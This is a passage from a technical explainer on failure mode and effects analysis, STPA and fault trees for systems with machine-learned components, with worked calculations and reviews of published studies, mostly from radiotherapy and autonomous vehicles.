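The calculation assumes that both checks are equally effective and that the errors the first check missed are no harder to find than the rest. The second assumption is doubtful for a model's errors. Suppose a model leaves 100 tumours unmarked, 60 of them easy to see and 40 very faint. Two physicians each find 90% of the easy ones that reach them and none of the faint ones, so the first finds 54 and the second finds 5 more. From these counts, the formulas estimate that there were about 60 unmarked tumours, that each physician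 catches 91%, and that both miss fewer than 1%. In fact, both miss 41 of the 100, so D should be 10 rather than the 4 that the calculation suggests.

Planting known errors avoids this problem if they include the hard cases. Kim and colleagues cite an exercise by Gopan and colleagues in which reviewers looked for errors planted in treatment plans. A single review had a D of 10 overall, though some kinds of error were easier to catch, with scores as low as 6. For the tumour model, the physicians should read the test scans at their usual pace with the model's marks on the screen, because that is the review the hospital will rely on. A test without the marks would not show how often they mislead the physicians.

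### Risk as probability times expected severity

Severity is hard to score when the same failure can be trivial or catastrophic. Pan and colleagues consider this common for agents: most of their failures do little damage, but a few are disastrous. As a simple measure of risk, they propose

risk ≈ P(failure) × E[severity | failure],

where the second term is the average severity of the failures that occur. If checks stop some failures, the team can include detection:

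risk ≈ P(failure) × P(undetected | failure) × E[severity | undetected failure].

The RPN has the same structure but uses ranks instead of quantities. To use the formula properly, the team needs a severity scale on which 10 is ten times as bad as 1, such as money lost or days in hospital. Averaging severity ranks would be a mistake for the same reason that multiplying them is.

Even with proper units, the average doesn't show how losses are distributed. Suppose two refund agents each fail in 1% of cases. Every failure of agent A costs $50. Agent B's failures cost $10 each, except for one in 1,000 that costs about $40,000. The expected loss is $0.50 per case for both. Over 10,000 cases a year, agent A loses about $5,000 every year, while agent B loses about $1,000 in most years and more than $40,000 roughly once in ten years. The difference may not matter to a large airline, but a small travel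 agency might not survive the bad year.

The average is also hard to estimate. A test of 1,000 cases would produce about ten failures of agent B, with only a 1% chance that the expensive one is among them. The testers would most likely conclude that a failure costs $10, a fifth of the true average. They have to look for the worst outcomes deliberately, by asking what the agent's tools allow it to do.

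Counting trivial failures together with serious ones causes a related problem. Kim and colleagues' clinic recorded every inaccurate organ outline, including a slice missing from an organ outside the irradiated area. O and D were both 10, compared with the experts' estimates of 6 and 5, but S was about 2 instead of 6.2 because most of the recorded errors were harmless. The resulting RPNs are almost the same (200 and 186), even though the first is for frequent, mostly harmless errors and the second is for occasional serious ones. Kim and colleagues prefer to set the severity of a failure mode before counting failures.

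### A procedure for scoring a model

A team can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. Give each row one effect and one severity, and keep trivial and serious versions of a failure in separate rows.
2. Split the row wherever the operating conditions change the error rate substantially, and record how common each condition is.
3. Enter the measured error rate instead of an occurrence rank, together with the number of test cases behind it. If nobody has measured the rate, write that down and use a cautious rank for the time being. Finding no failures doesn't justify a rank of 1, because a small test can't detect a low rate.
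4. Name the check that is supposed to catch the failure and enter the share that it misses under that condition.
5. Multiply these figures to get the expected number of undetected failures, and rank rows of similar severity by it.
6. Take out every row with a severity of, say, 9 or 10, and make a separate decision about each, however low the product.

For the tumour model, suppose that physicians overlook 20% of the model's misses on sharp scans and 50% on blurred ones:

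| Failure mode | Severity | Share of scans | Error rate | Physician overlooks it | Undetected per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour unmarked, sharp scan | 8 | 95% | 0.1% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Tumour unmarked, blurred scan | 8 | 5% | 8% | 50% | 20 |
| Result filed under the wrong patient | 10 | All | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

Only one scan in twenty is blurred, but blurred scans account for 91% of the tumours that both the model and the physician miss. The actual risk per scan is 200 times as high for a blurred scan (4%) as for a sharp one (0.02%). With ranks, the RPN for blurred scans would be less than three times as high (10 × 8 × 10 = 800, compared with 4 × 8 × 9 = 288). The hospital could repeat blurred scans, or have a second physician read them without the model's marks.

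The wrong-patient row has no number to rank it by, but step 6 keeps it from being placed at the bottom of the table for that reason. The hospital can have its software compare the patient's identity on every scan and its result without first finding out how often they differ.

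## How complete and repeatable an FMEA is

Careful scoring is of little use if the table omits the failures that later happen, or if another team would have produced a quite different table. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly in hospitals.

### An AI-driven treatment system after its first year

The radiotherapy department of University Hospital Würzburg analysed an AI-driven treatment system before using it on patients and again a year later. In conventional radiotherapy, staff plan the dose on a scan made before the first session. Würzburg's machine, the Ethos, makes a new scan at every session because organs such as the bladder change shape from day to day. Its software outlines the organs and the target on that scan and proposes an adapted plan. A radiation oncologist reviews the outlines and chooses the plan, and a medical physicist checks the dose before treatment begins.

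In spring 2022, the team listed 122 failure modes. It had only training and test runs to draw on, so it limited the first year to the pelvic region as a precaution. Over that year, the department delivered 400 adaptive sessions and encouraged staff to report every irregularity through a web form, including errors caught in time. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) reports 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatment. The team then merged similar rows and added new ones, which left 111 failure modes.

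Some of the irregularities were in the first table and some were not:

| What happened in adaptive treatment | Times | In the first table? |
|---|---|---|
| The software's outline of the target was not good enough | 24 | Yes, below the top 20 |
| The new plan put too much dose in or next to the target | 4 | Yes, below the top 20 |
| The target outgrew the area that the machine could treat | 1 | No |
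| The software could not produce an adapted plan | 1 | No |
| Outlines that should change daily stayed as they were in the first plan | 1 | No |

Most of the unforeseen failures combined an ordinary event with a limitation of the system. The outgrown target only just fitted the treatment field when staff made the first plan. A slight shift of the patient or a change in anatomy was then enough to make the adapted plan unusable, because the machine can't add a second field centre during a session. The frozen outlines resulted from a few unintended clicks. An analyst who asked how each part of the machine might break would have found neither of these failures.

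Wegener and colleagues conclude that the first analysis captured relevant failure modes but could not predict every scenario. They don't count how many of the 66 logged irregularities matched a row in the table, so their study gives no hit rate. Most of the logged irregularities are errors that routine quality assurance caught. An error that the team didn't anticipate and the routine checks missed would be missing from both the log and the table.

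The FMEA left out conventional treatments on the same machine, which was a larger gap than any missing row. The other 60 irregularities occurred in those treatments. (The text of the paper gives 56, but the entries in its list add up to 60.) In 27 of these cases, staff failed to enter a session by hand in the hospital's record system, which the Ethos doesn't update automatically. Almost half of the recorded irregularities were therefore outside the scope of the analysis, and Wegener and colleagues advise new users to analyse conventional treatments too.

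The ranking changed more than the list did. Only seven of the twenty highest-ranked failure modes had been in the top twenty a year earlier. Eleven had moved up from lower ranks, and two were new risks from steps the department had added to its workflow. The original top-ranked failure mode, a physicist's incomplete check of the plan, dropped out of the top twenty. The department had reduced some risks in the meantime and changed its scoring scale, so the new ranking doesn't prove that the first one was wrong.

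### Why the most common failure ranked nineteenth

Poor target outlines were by far the most common irregularity in adaptive treatment. Staff recorded 24 in 400 sessions (6%), a rate that would get the maximum occurrence score on Huq and colleagues' scale. Yet the failure mode "software-generated target volumes incorrect" was only nineteenth in the revised ranking, with an RPN of 43.2.

The likely reason is detection, since a physician looks at the outline in every session and corrects it if necessary. A poor outline therefore usually takes extra time to fix but does no harm. If the team scored occurrence at 8, for example, severity times detection would have to be 5.4, so a severity of 5 would put the detection score close to 1.

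But when a physician corrects the outline, part of the risk moves to other rows. The highest-ranked failure mode, with an RPN of 102.4, is that a stand-in physician doesn't know the patient's details and so doesn't use the best possible outlines. A physician editing the target incorrectly ranks fifteenth. Every poor outline creates another opportunity for both failures. A manager who looked only at row 19 could underestimate how much the software's outlines matter, because better ones would also reduce the risk in row 15. The team expected to lower the RPN of row 19 to 14.3 by outlining the tumour region itself and letting the software add the safety margin mathematically.

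The team also scored a hypothetical workflow in which radiation therapists work alone after the first session and call a physician only if they need one. The RPN of row 19 rose only from 43.2 to 46.4, a surprisingly small increase if the physician's review is what makes poor outlines harmless. Perhaps therapists would notice poor outlines just as well, but the department had never tried this workflow, so the score is a guess. Giving therapists scans with deliberately faulty outlines would be a better test.

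### Checking a table against incident reports

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) provides a rougher test of completeness, on a process without AI. Two teams at an English hospital trust carried out separate FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The study compared the results with three years of the trust's incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of the 22 relevant cases (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions with the wrong route for the drug.

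Two more rows would therefore have covered all 22 incidents. The omitted dose was a particularly avoidable gap, because both teams had mapped the step "give the drug", and applying the guide word "missing" to that step identifies the failure immediately. Applying the full set of guide words to every step takes little effort and can catch such gaps, even when the discussion seems to have covered everything.

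Shebl and colleagues also found little relationship between how often staff reported a failure and how often the teams expected it. The reports described no harm or minor harm, whereas most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7. These differences are weaker evidence against the tables, because staff report few of the errors they make. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which a reporting system captured about 6% of the adverse events found in patients' records, and another in which a reporting system captured 1% of prescribing errors. Under-reporting can make a common failure look rare, but it can't explain why a table omitted a failure that staff did report.

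### Two teams, one process

The same two FMEAs show how much depends on who is in the room. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, gave both teams the same topic, ground rules and leadership. They described the process in much the same way but disagreed about how it might fail:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | 50 | 50 | 17 |
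| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Range of RPNs | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 | |
| Five highest-ranked failure modes | | | None |

Even for the 17 failure modes that both teams found, team 2's RPNs added up to almost four times team 1's. If every failure mode with an RPN of 168 or more needed action, team 1 would have had three problems to solve and team 2 would have had thirty-four. With a cut-off of 200, team 1 would have had none.

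The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both teams missed. If the teams worked independently and every failure mode was equally easy to think of, the total would be about 50 × 50 / 17, or 147. Together they found 83 different ones, just over half. The estimated total could be too low because obvious failures turn up on both lists, or too high because two descriptions of the same failure may be counted as different failures.

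Some of the disagreement came from expertise. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while team 2 had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. Some of it may reflect real differences between the participants' two hospitals. One of team 2's five main worries was delayed results from an off-site laboratory, which would matter less in a hospital with its own laboratory. With only two teams and one topic, the study can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a single team's ranking is a poor basis for deciding where to spend money.

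How a team combines its members' scores also affects the results. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different scoring procedures ranked failure modes differently, and that team members' scores varied considerably. They suggest that teams agree on scores by discussion, because people then have to explain their reasons. The Würzburg team averaged individual scores instead. If three people give detection scores of 1, 1 and 10, the average is 4, the same as if all three had given a 4. The average hides the score of 10, which may come from someone who knows of a case that the check doesn't catch.

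Teams are unlikely to agree more about AI systems, because they have less experience with them to share. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) review ways to improve FMEA in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. They observe that identifying failure modes becomes speculative when a technology has no failure history, and that FMEA often misses unexpected interactions between components. An AI system with several models, tools and reviewers has many such interactions.

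A second team would help, but few organizations can spare the staff time. Würzburg's revision took around 100 hours, made up of seven meetings of about an hour and about two hours of scoring per person, and preparing the meetings took roughly as long again. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes a similar average of 96 hours for published FMEAs in healthcare, based on eight people meeting eight times for an hour and a half. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in paediatric and adolescent care in which staff proposed 19 topics but completed only eight analyses. Seven of the others failed for lack of time. A quicker precaution is to have two or three people list failure modes separately before the first meeting. If their lists barely overlap, the team has more failure modes to find.

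### What STPA does differently

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For each command, or control action, the analyst asks how omitting it, giving it wrongly or giving it at the wrong time could be unsafe. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe control action, such as missing feedback. STPA doesn't estimate probabilities.

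Applied to adaptive radiotherapy, the questions might produce the following entries:

| Control action: physician approves the day's outlines | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The patient waits and the team cannot use the adapted plan |
| Given wrongly | The beam misses part of the target |
| Given too late | The bladder has filled since the scan, so a correct outline no longer matches the patient |

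Engineers value STPA for entries like the late approval. The software drew a good outline and the physician judged it correctly, so an FMEA of either would list no failure. Würzburg guards against this hazard with a second scan just before treatment, but staff omitted that scan three times in the first year.

### Comparisons of STPA with FMEA

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and use by artists.

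Each method produced 22 entries for data preparation. The FMEA covered how each of six filtering steps, such as removing sensitive or non-English material, could filter too little, too much or not at all. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, so that the model would work less well for artists from the groups that coin them. Only the STPA produced entries about how teams work together, such as the team responsible for ethical requirements sending them to the product team too late, but the FMEA produced RPNs for setting priorities.

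The difference is smaller than it looks. One of the FMEA's rows gives "no requirement to filter data for sensitive data" as a cause, so the FMEA did include a missing requirement, though not who should have supplied it. The analysts had also put both teams into the STPA's control structure, while their FMEA covered only the filters. A process FMEA that started one step earlier, as Schmitt and colleagues' list does with its step for data requests, could have had a row for late requirements. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. Rismani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. It shows that both methods can uncover social harms as well as technical faults, but it can't establish which method finds more.

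Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, set out to measure exactly that. They divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each group used a different method for each system, and over the experiment every method met every system once. The students had to derive safety requirements for the software:

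| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is more effective but takes beginners longer. Rotating the groups was a good choice because it kept one strong group from deciding the result for a single method. But there are reasons for caution. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which is possible only if no requirement appeared on two lists or if shared requirements were counted more than once. The column therefore compares the lengths of the lists, not which requirements students found with one method and missed with another. The requirement types came partly from a classification by Leveson, which may favour STPA, the method she invented. The students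 had two hours for each task, and those using STPA took 116 minutes on average, so they may have run out of time.

The experiment also produced only nine group reports, written by students who mostly had no background in safety analysis, on systems without learned components. STPA plausibly leads beginners to write down more requirements about software, but it is not known whether experienced analysts would find more hazards in an AI system with STPA than with a thorough FMEA. When a person must approve a model's output, there is a good case for using both methods, with FMEA to analyze the wrong outputs and STPA to analyze the approval.

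### Language models as drafters

Listing failure modes takes a long time, so a language model that suggests them is attractive. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. They studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based system from MD Anderson Cancer Center that automatically outlines organs and plans radiation treatment. Experts had already analysed the system twice, listing 290 failure modes in the second analysis. Team members then each asked a language model for more, choosing their own model and prompts. They used four models in all.

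The models proposed 190 failure modes. The team rejected 44 as too vague, implausible or irrelevant to the system, and another 67 were duplicates. That left 79 new ones, or 42% of the suggestions. The experts then scored them, and only three had an RPN above 125, the threshold for high risk in the earlier work:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone skips the quality check | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
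| Everyone assumes that a colleague is responsible | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the job of checking the outlines | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

All three describe a check that is skipped because responsibility for it is unclear. The earlier analysis already listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues consider the skipped check new because users now assume that the software or a colleague has already done it, whereas in the earlier analysis they trusted the automatic plan too much. In FMEA terms, that is a new cause of a known failure mode. Listing it may still be useful, since clearer roles would address it and a warning about trusting the software might not.

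Two groups of clinical users in South Africa reviewed the ten highest-ranked suggestions. They found the problems with responsibility plausible but said their own procedures already assign the checks to physicists and oncologists. They considered the risk of exporting the wrong plan, which the experts had ranked ninth, a more practical concern.

The experiment shows that the list of 290 failure modes was incomplete, but that most of the additions mattered little. It can't show that language models find failure modes people overlook, because no group of experts spent the same time looking without the models. We also can't tell which approach worked best, because the choice of models and prompts was left open. Newer models may do better than these four.

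The models' scores needed even more correction than their suggestions. Their average severity was 7.3, compared with the experts' 4.1, and their average detection score was 5.4, compared with 2.8. This raised the mean RPN to 110, about three times the experts' 36. Part of the excess arose because the team kept the higher RPN whenever it merged duplicates. The models' ranking also had almost nothing in common with the experts' ranking, so lowering all the scores equally would not have made it usable. For a pair of failure modes, the two rankings agreed on which was riskier only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experts agreed on their own scores without looking at the models' scores, which was a sensible precaution because a team that sees a 7 first may find it hard to settle on a 4.

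## Building a fault tree that contains a learned component

A learned component may make mistakes every day, so safety depends on what else has to go wrong before a mistake does harm. A fault tree can show these combinations of failures.

### The Bern tree

After their FMEA of the imaging workflow, Mercolli and colleagues drew a fault tree for it. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
Wrong treatment                                (top event)
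└── OR
    ├── Treatment wrongly administered
    └── Wrong prescription
        └── AND
            ├── Physicians don't notice the error
            └── Faulty AI output
                └── OR
                    ├── Problem with the input
                    └── Problem with the model
```

Problems with the input include random variation in the scan, the wrong file format and an incomplete transfer. Problems with the model include using one that doesn't suit the task.

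Mercolli and colleagues regard AND gates as a safety feature, because several things must go wrong before an error passes. At an OR gate, any single error passes, so they advise hospitals to start there when placing checks. A check's position relative to the gate also matters. A physician who reviews the AI output is above the lower OR gate and can catch errors from both the input and the model, while a file format check is below the gate and catches only one kind of input error.

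Because of the AND gate, a hospital could in principle focus on making sure that physicians notice every error, however unreliable the model is. In their 2022 preprint, Mercolli and colleagues warn that only one step would then prevent a model failure from harming the patient, and they recommend several barriers instead.

They also write that a wrong prescription occurs only if the AI output is wrong and the physicians don't notice. Their own FMEA contradicts this, since it lists human error and poor reading conditions as causes of a faulty interpretation, and both can occur when the AI output is correct. Comparing the FMEA with the fault tree is a quick way to find such gaps, because every FMEA row that can lead to the top event should appear in the tree.

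### Drawing a tree step by step

Before drawing the fault tree, the analyst needs to list the conditions the system needs to work. *Requirements and Risks II*, a set of slides by Kang for a university course on machine learning, uses a lane-keeping assistant as an example. The vehicle is required to stay in its lane. To meet that requirement, the detector must identify the lane markings and the controller must steer correctly. The designers also assume that the sensors are accurate, the steering wheel works and the driver responds to warnings. A violation of the requirement becomes the top event, and violations of the other conditions are candidate causes. Listing the conditions makes the analyst less likely to overlook the driver, who isn't part of the software.

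For the tumour model, the top event might be "a lesion goes untreated", where a lesion is a tumour that the physician should have reported. Treating healthy tissue is a different unwanted event and needs its own tree. The analyst should consider both trees together, because a more sensitive setting would make the model miss fewer lesions but mark more healthy tissue.

Next, the analyst asks what would be immediately sufficient for the top event. It is tempting to write "the model misses the lesion", but that skips the people in between. The immediate causes are that the lesion is missing from the physician's report, or that the prescription is wrong. Either is enough, so they go under an OR gate. The analyst then asks the same question about the missing lesion. It stays out of the report if it is missing from the AI output and the physician doesn't catch it, which calls for an AND gate. The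 result is this tree, with invented probabilities for each lesion:

```
Lesion goes untreated                            (top event)
└── OR
    ├── Prescription is wrong                    0.0005
    └── Lesion missing from the report
        └── AND
            ├── Physician doesn't catch it       0.02
            └── Lesion missing from the AI output
                └── OR
                    ├── Model misses it          0.03
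                    └── Input is faulty          0.001
```

The 0.03 would come from testing the model on scans with known lesions. The 0.02 is the share of lesions missing from the AI output that the physician also overlooks. It is probably too low if the physician relies on the model.

Replacing each gate with its inputs gives three minimal cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of total |
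|---|---|---|
| Model misses the lesion, physician doesn't catch it | 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006 | 53.6% |
| Input is faulty, physician doesn't catch it | 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 | 1.8% |
| Prescription is wrong | 0.0005 | 44.6% |

If the events are independent, the lesion is missing from the AI output with probability 1 − 0.97 × 0.999 = 0.031, and from the report with probability 0.031 × 0.02 = 0.00062. The top event then has probability 1 − (1 − 0.00062) × (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0011, which is one lesion in about 890.

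A wrong prescription is 60 times less likely than a miss by the model, but it contributes almost as much to the probability of the top event because the tree has no safeguard against it. A perfect model would lower that probability only to 0.00052.

Kang gives two ways to improve a design: eliminate a minimal cut set, or add events to it so that more has to go wrong. Suppose a second person checks every prescription and catches 90% of the wrong ones. This adds a second event to the third cut set, which lowers its probability to 0.00005 and reduces the total by 40%, to 0.00067. Halving the model's miss rate would reduce the total by only 27%.

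Once the tree is finished, the analyst should ask how the top event could still happen if none of the basic events occurred. In this tree, it could happen if the model marks the lesion but the physician dismisses the mark as a false alarm. If physicians wrongly dismissed one correct mark in 1,000, the probability of the top event would rise to about 0.0021, nearly twice the first estimate.

This extra branch combines a failure with a success, because the physician can dismiss a mark only if the model has made one. Jahanian explains that successes have long been controversial in fault trees and that some software assumes they are certain. That assumption works when failures are rare. Here it would raise the branch's probability from 0.00097 to 0.001, which hardly matters, but it would double the probability for a model that found only half of the lesions.

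### Where to stop

The analyst can stop at "main pump fails" because failure records exist for whole pumps. The equivalent event for a learned component is "model gives wrong output". The analyst can justify stopping there because testers can count wrong outputs, but the team can't tell from a 3% miss rate why the model fails or what to change.

The analyst can't split the event further into a gap in the training data, distribution shift and overfitting, because one missed lesion may result from all three and nobody can observe these causes separately. Retraining experiments don't solve the problem either. Suppose a model misses 30 of 1,000 test lesions. It would find 15 of them with more training data, 12 with a measure against overfitting, and 18 with both. Adding 15 and 12 would count nine lesions twice, so the analyst can't assign each cause its own probability and put them under an OR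 gate. Such causes fit better in a process FMEA, where the team can act on them without knowing how many errors each one produces.

Splitting the event by observable conditions is more useful, as in the FMEA rows for sharp and blurred scans. If physicians also overlook more lesions on blurred scans, each group of scans needs its own AND gate, with its own miss rate for the physician.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) defines the probability of such a basic event as the total probability of all inputs on which the model is wrong. A model that no longer learns and involves no randomness always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic, unlike a pump's random breakdowns. When it fails is random only because the inputs it receives are. Pai calls this kind of failure "insufficient performance".

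This departs from normal practice in aviation, where engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. The more serious the effects of a software failure would be, the more rigorous the development process they require.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the learned component confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. It is safer to end this branch of the fault tree at "component doesn't confirm the sign", and measure how often that happens, than to continue to the 12 individual images. Successive images of a sign look much alike, so a network that misses the sign in one image is likely to miss it in the next. If the analyst treated the images as independent and one detection were enough, a network that missed 49% of images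 would appear to miss only about one sign in 5,000 (0.49¹² ≈ 0.0002).

### Weaknesses and triggering conditions

A fault tree that contains only broken parts leaves out triggering conditions such as low sun. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a presentation by Siemens engineer Zeller at a 2023 systems engineering symposium, describes trees that include them. In these trees, a "deficiency" is the combination of a weakness and the condition that triggers it, and it appears alongside ordinary faults.

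Zeller's team tried this on a small rover that avoids collisions using ultrasonic sensors and a camera with a neural network that detects pedestrians. A much simplified tree might look like this (the causes are invented):

```
Rover hits a pedestrian                                     (top event)
└── AND
    ├── Ultrasonic sensors give no warning
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Sensors are broken
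    │       └── Soft clothing + sensors need a strong echo  (deficiency)
    └── Network misses the pedestrian
        └── OR
            ├── Camera is broken
            └── Low sun + network performs poorly in glare  (deficiency)
```

This tree has four minimal cut sets. If it contained only faults, it would have just one, consisting of broken sensors and a broken camera. One of the three additional sets consists of a low sun and a pedestrian in a thick coat, with no broken parts. Since low sun and thick coats are both common on winter afternoons, this set may well be the most important of the four.

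Zeller reports that the case study showed that the method is feasible and that the cut sets reveal where safety measures are missing. But there was no way yet to assign probabilities to deficiencies, so the rover's tree can't be used to calculate how often it will hit somebody. Zeller also notes that it is sometimes better to show a weakness and the condition that triggers it as separate events. For example, low sun might trigger weaknesses in two components, and the tree should show it as the same event in both places.

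Conditions also influence one another, and an ordinary tree that treats them as independent basic events can't represent this. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. The paper models a driving system with two sensors, using made-up but realistic data. One sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the other with distant objects and dense traffic. Dense traffic also hides objects, so it affects both sensors.

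This changed which conditions mattered most. Gansch and colleagues measured how much each one raises the probability that the system misses an object. Hidden objects ranked third of the four in the fault tree but first in the network. According to the tree, eliminating dense traffic would eliminate missed objects altogether, but in the network it reduced them by a factor of 3.6.

The network also allows for conditions with more than two states, such as sun, cloud, rain and snow, and for causes that don't always produce their effects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) models such causes by giving each connection between two functions a probability that a fault will pass along it. If all those probabilities are 1, the result is an ordinary fault tree.

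The extra detail in a Bayesian network requires more data. An event with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, while an AND or OR gate in a fault tree needs none of its own. A team with few test results may do better with a fault tree if the team looks for conditions that affect several branches.

### Trees for components

Developers may retrain a model several times a year, and redrawing a large tree each time is slow and error-prone. Component fault trees make updates easier by giving each component its own small tree. *ArChes* (2021) explains that this tree shows how failures at the component's inputs and faults inside it lead to failures at its outputs. Analysts connect the small trees the same way the components are connected. They can convert the result into an ordinary fault tree, so the method changes how they organize the analysis but not what it can express.

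For the tumour model, the small tree would have "faulty scan" as an input failure and "lesion unmarked" as an output failure. If the developers replace the model, the analyst updates this small tree and leaves the physician's tree unchanged. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) describes this as an advantage over ordinary trees, in which analysts have to decide where a change belongs. However, a new model can affect other parts of the system even if the connections stay the same. If it marks far more healthy tissue, for example, physicians may start to dismiss correct marks.

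Analysts start modeling a redundant component by duplicating its small fault tree. Doing this for two copies of the same learned model would suggest a safety benefit that doesn't exist, because both copies make the same mistake on the same input.

### Trees for order and time

An ordinary AND gate doesn't account for the order in which two events happen. Suppose a hospital uses a monitor that warns staff when scans start to look different from the training data. It is dangerous for the monitor to break before the scans change, because then nobody receives a warning, but if the scans change first, the monitor warns staff while it still works.

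Dynamic fault trees, which Wang and colleagues mention as an extension of the classical method, add gates such as the priority-AND, which requires its inputs to occur in a particular order. Suppose two events each have a 1% chance of happening in a given month, independently and at a random time, and nobody reverses either during the month. An AND gate gives a probability of 0.0001 that both happen, while a priority-AND gate gives 0.00005 because the two orders are equally likely.

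These trees need data on when events happened as well as how often. *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data* (2022) builds trees from the sensor records of domestic heaters, but it produces only AND and OR gates and describes dynamic failures as a much harder problem.

Some methods update the safety assessment while the system is running. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) tests one on a vehicle that reads speed limit signs. When the assessment ignored the possibility of a misread sign, it showed a fully safe state even when the vehicle was exceeding the true limit. Adding a component that estimates whether to trust the sign reader allowed the system to switch to its most cautious response, but also caused a false alarm. The test covered only a handful of cases, but they show the danger of leaving the model's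 errors out of a safety assessment.

### From the top event to a target for the model

An analyst can also work down from the top of a fault tree to find how good a model needs to be. Suppose a hospital accepts one untreated lesion in 1,000. Wrong prescriptions account for 0.0005, which leaves 0.0005 for lesions missing from the report. The physician overlooks 2% of the lesions missing from the AI output, so the output can omit at most 0.0005 / 0.02 = 2.5% of lesions. Faulty input accounts for 0.1%, so the model can miss at most about 2.4%. The model in the example misses 3%, so it isn't good enough.

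The target depends heavily on the rest of the tree. If the physician overlooked 4% instead of 2%, the model could miss only about 1.15%. If the hospital accepted only one untreated lesion in 2,000, no model would be good enough, because wrong prescriptions alone would use up the allowance.

Pai's example starts from a similar calculation. A fault tree from earlier work allows the learned component to cause 4 lost warnings per 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two "No Entry" signs per flight on average, so the component's target is 2 lost warnings per 10,000 signs. Confusing the probability per flight with the probability per sign would make the target wrong by a factor of two.

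*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies a longer version of this procedure to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. The researchers began with a HAZOP instead of an FMEA, applying guide words such as "wrong value" and "too late" to the data that pass between the vehicle's components. One entry concerns the data that the object detector sends to the navigation software. A misclassified object could make the vehicle steer erratically, come too close to the equipment it is inspecting or collide with it.

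A HAZOP entry doesn't translate directly into a tree, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote out each hazard as a chain of events from cause to consequence, and each chain became a path in the fault tree, with gates where paths meet. One chain runs from a misclassification through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. The misclassification is the basic event, and its probability is the chance that the model misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile.

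The next step would be to set a limit for the top event and derive from it a limit for misclassifications. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the top-event limit on how well human divers and remote operators do the same work, but note a lack of data on their performance. They therefore estimate how often the model errs without a system-level target to compare the estimate with. Their study shows how to connect a hazard to a learned component, but it does not establish whether this particular model is good enough.

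The model's error rate is per input, but an operator wants to know the risk per mission. This type of detector can process 100 images per second, which adds up to 60,000 images in a ten-minute mission. An error rate of 0.1% would mean about 60 misclassified images, most of which might be harmless if they were spread out. If the analyst entered 0.001 as the probability of the basic event, it would cover only one image. To get a probability for the whole mission, the analyst first has to decide how many consecutive errors would bring the vehicle too close. Dong and colleagues also assess only the model's classifications, and leave localization, tracking and timely detection for later work.

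### What a tree can't draw well

Basic events either happen or don't, which makes gradual degradation hard to represent. Suppose the hospital starts treating different patients and the model's miss rate rises from 3% to 5% over a year. The analyst can recalculate the tree, which gives 0.0015 instead of 0.0011, but the model didn't fail at any particular moment. A dynamic tree doesn't solve this, since its gates also need events that happen at a particular time. The analyst could define "miss rate exceeds 5%" as an event, but a rate of 4.9% would be almost as bad and wouldn't appear in the tree.

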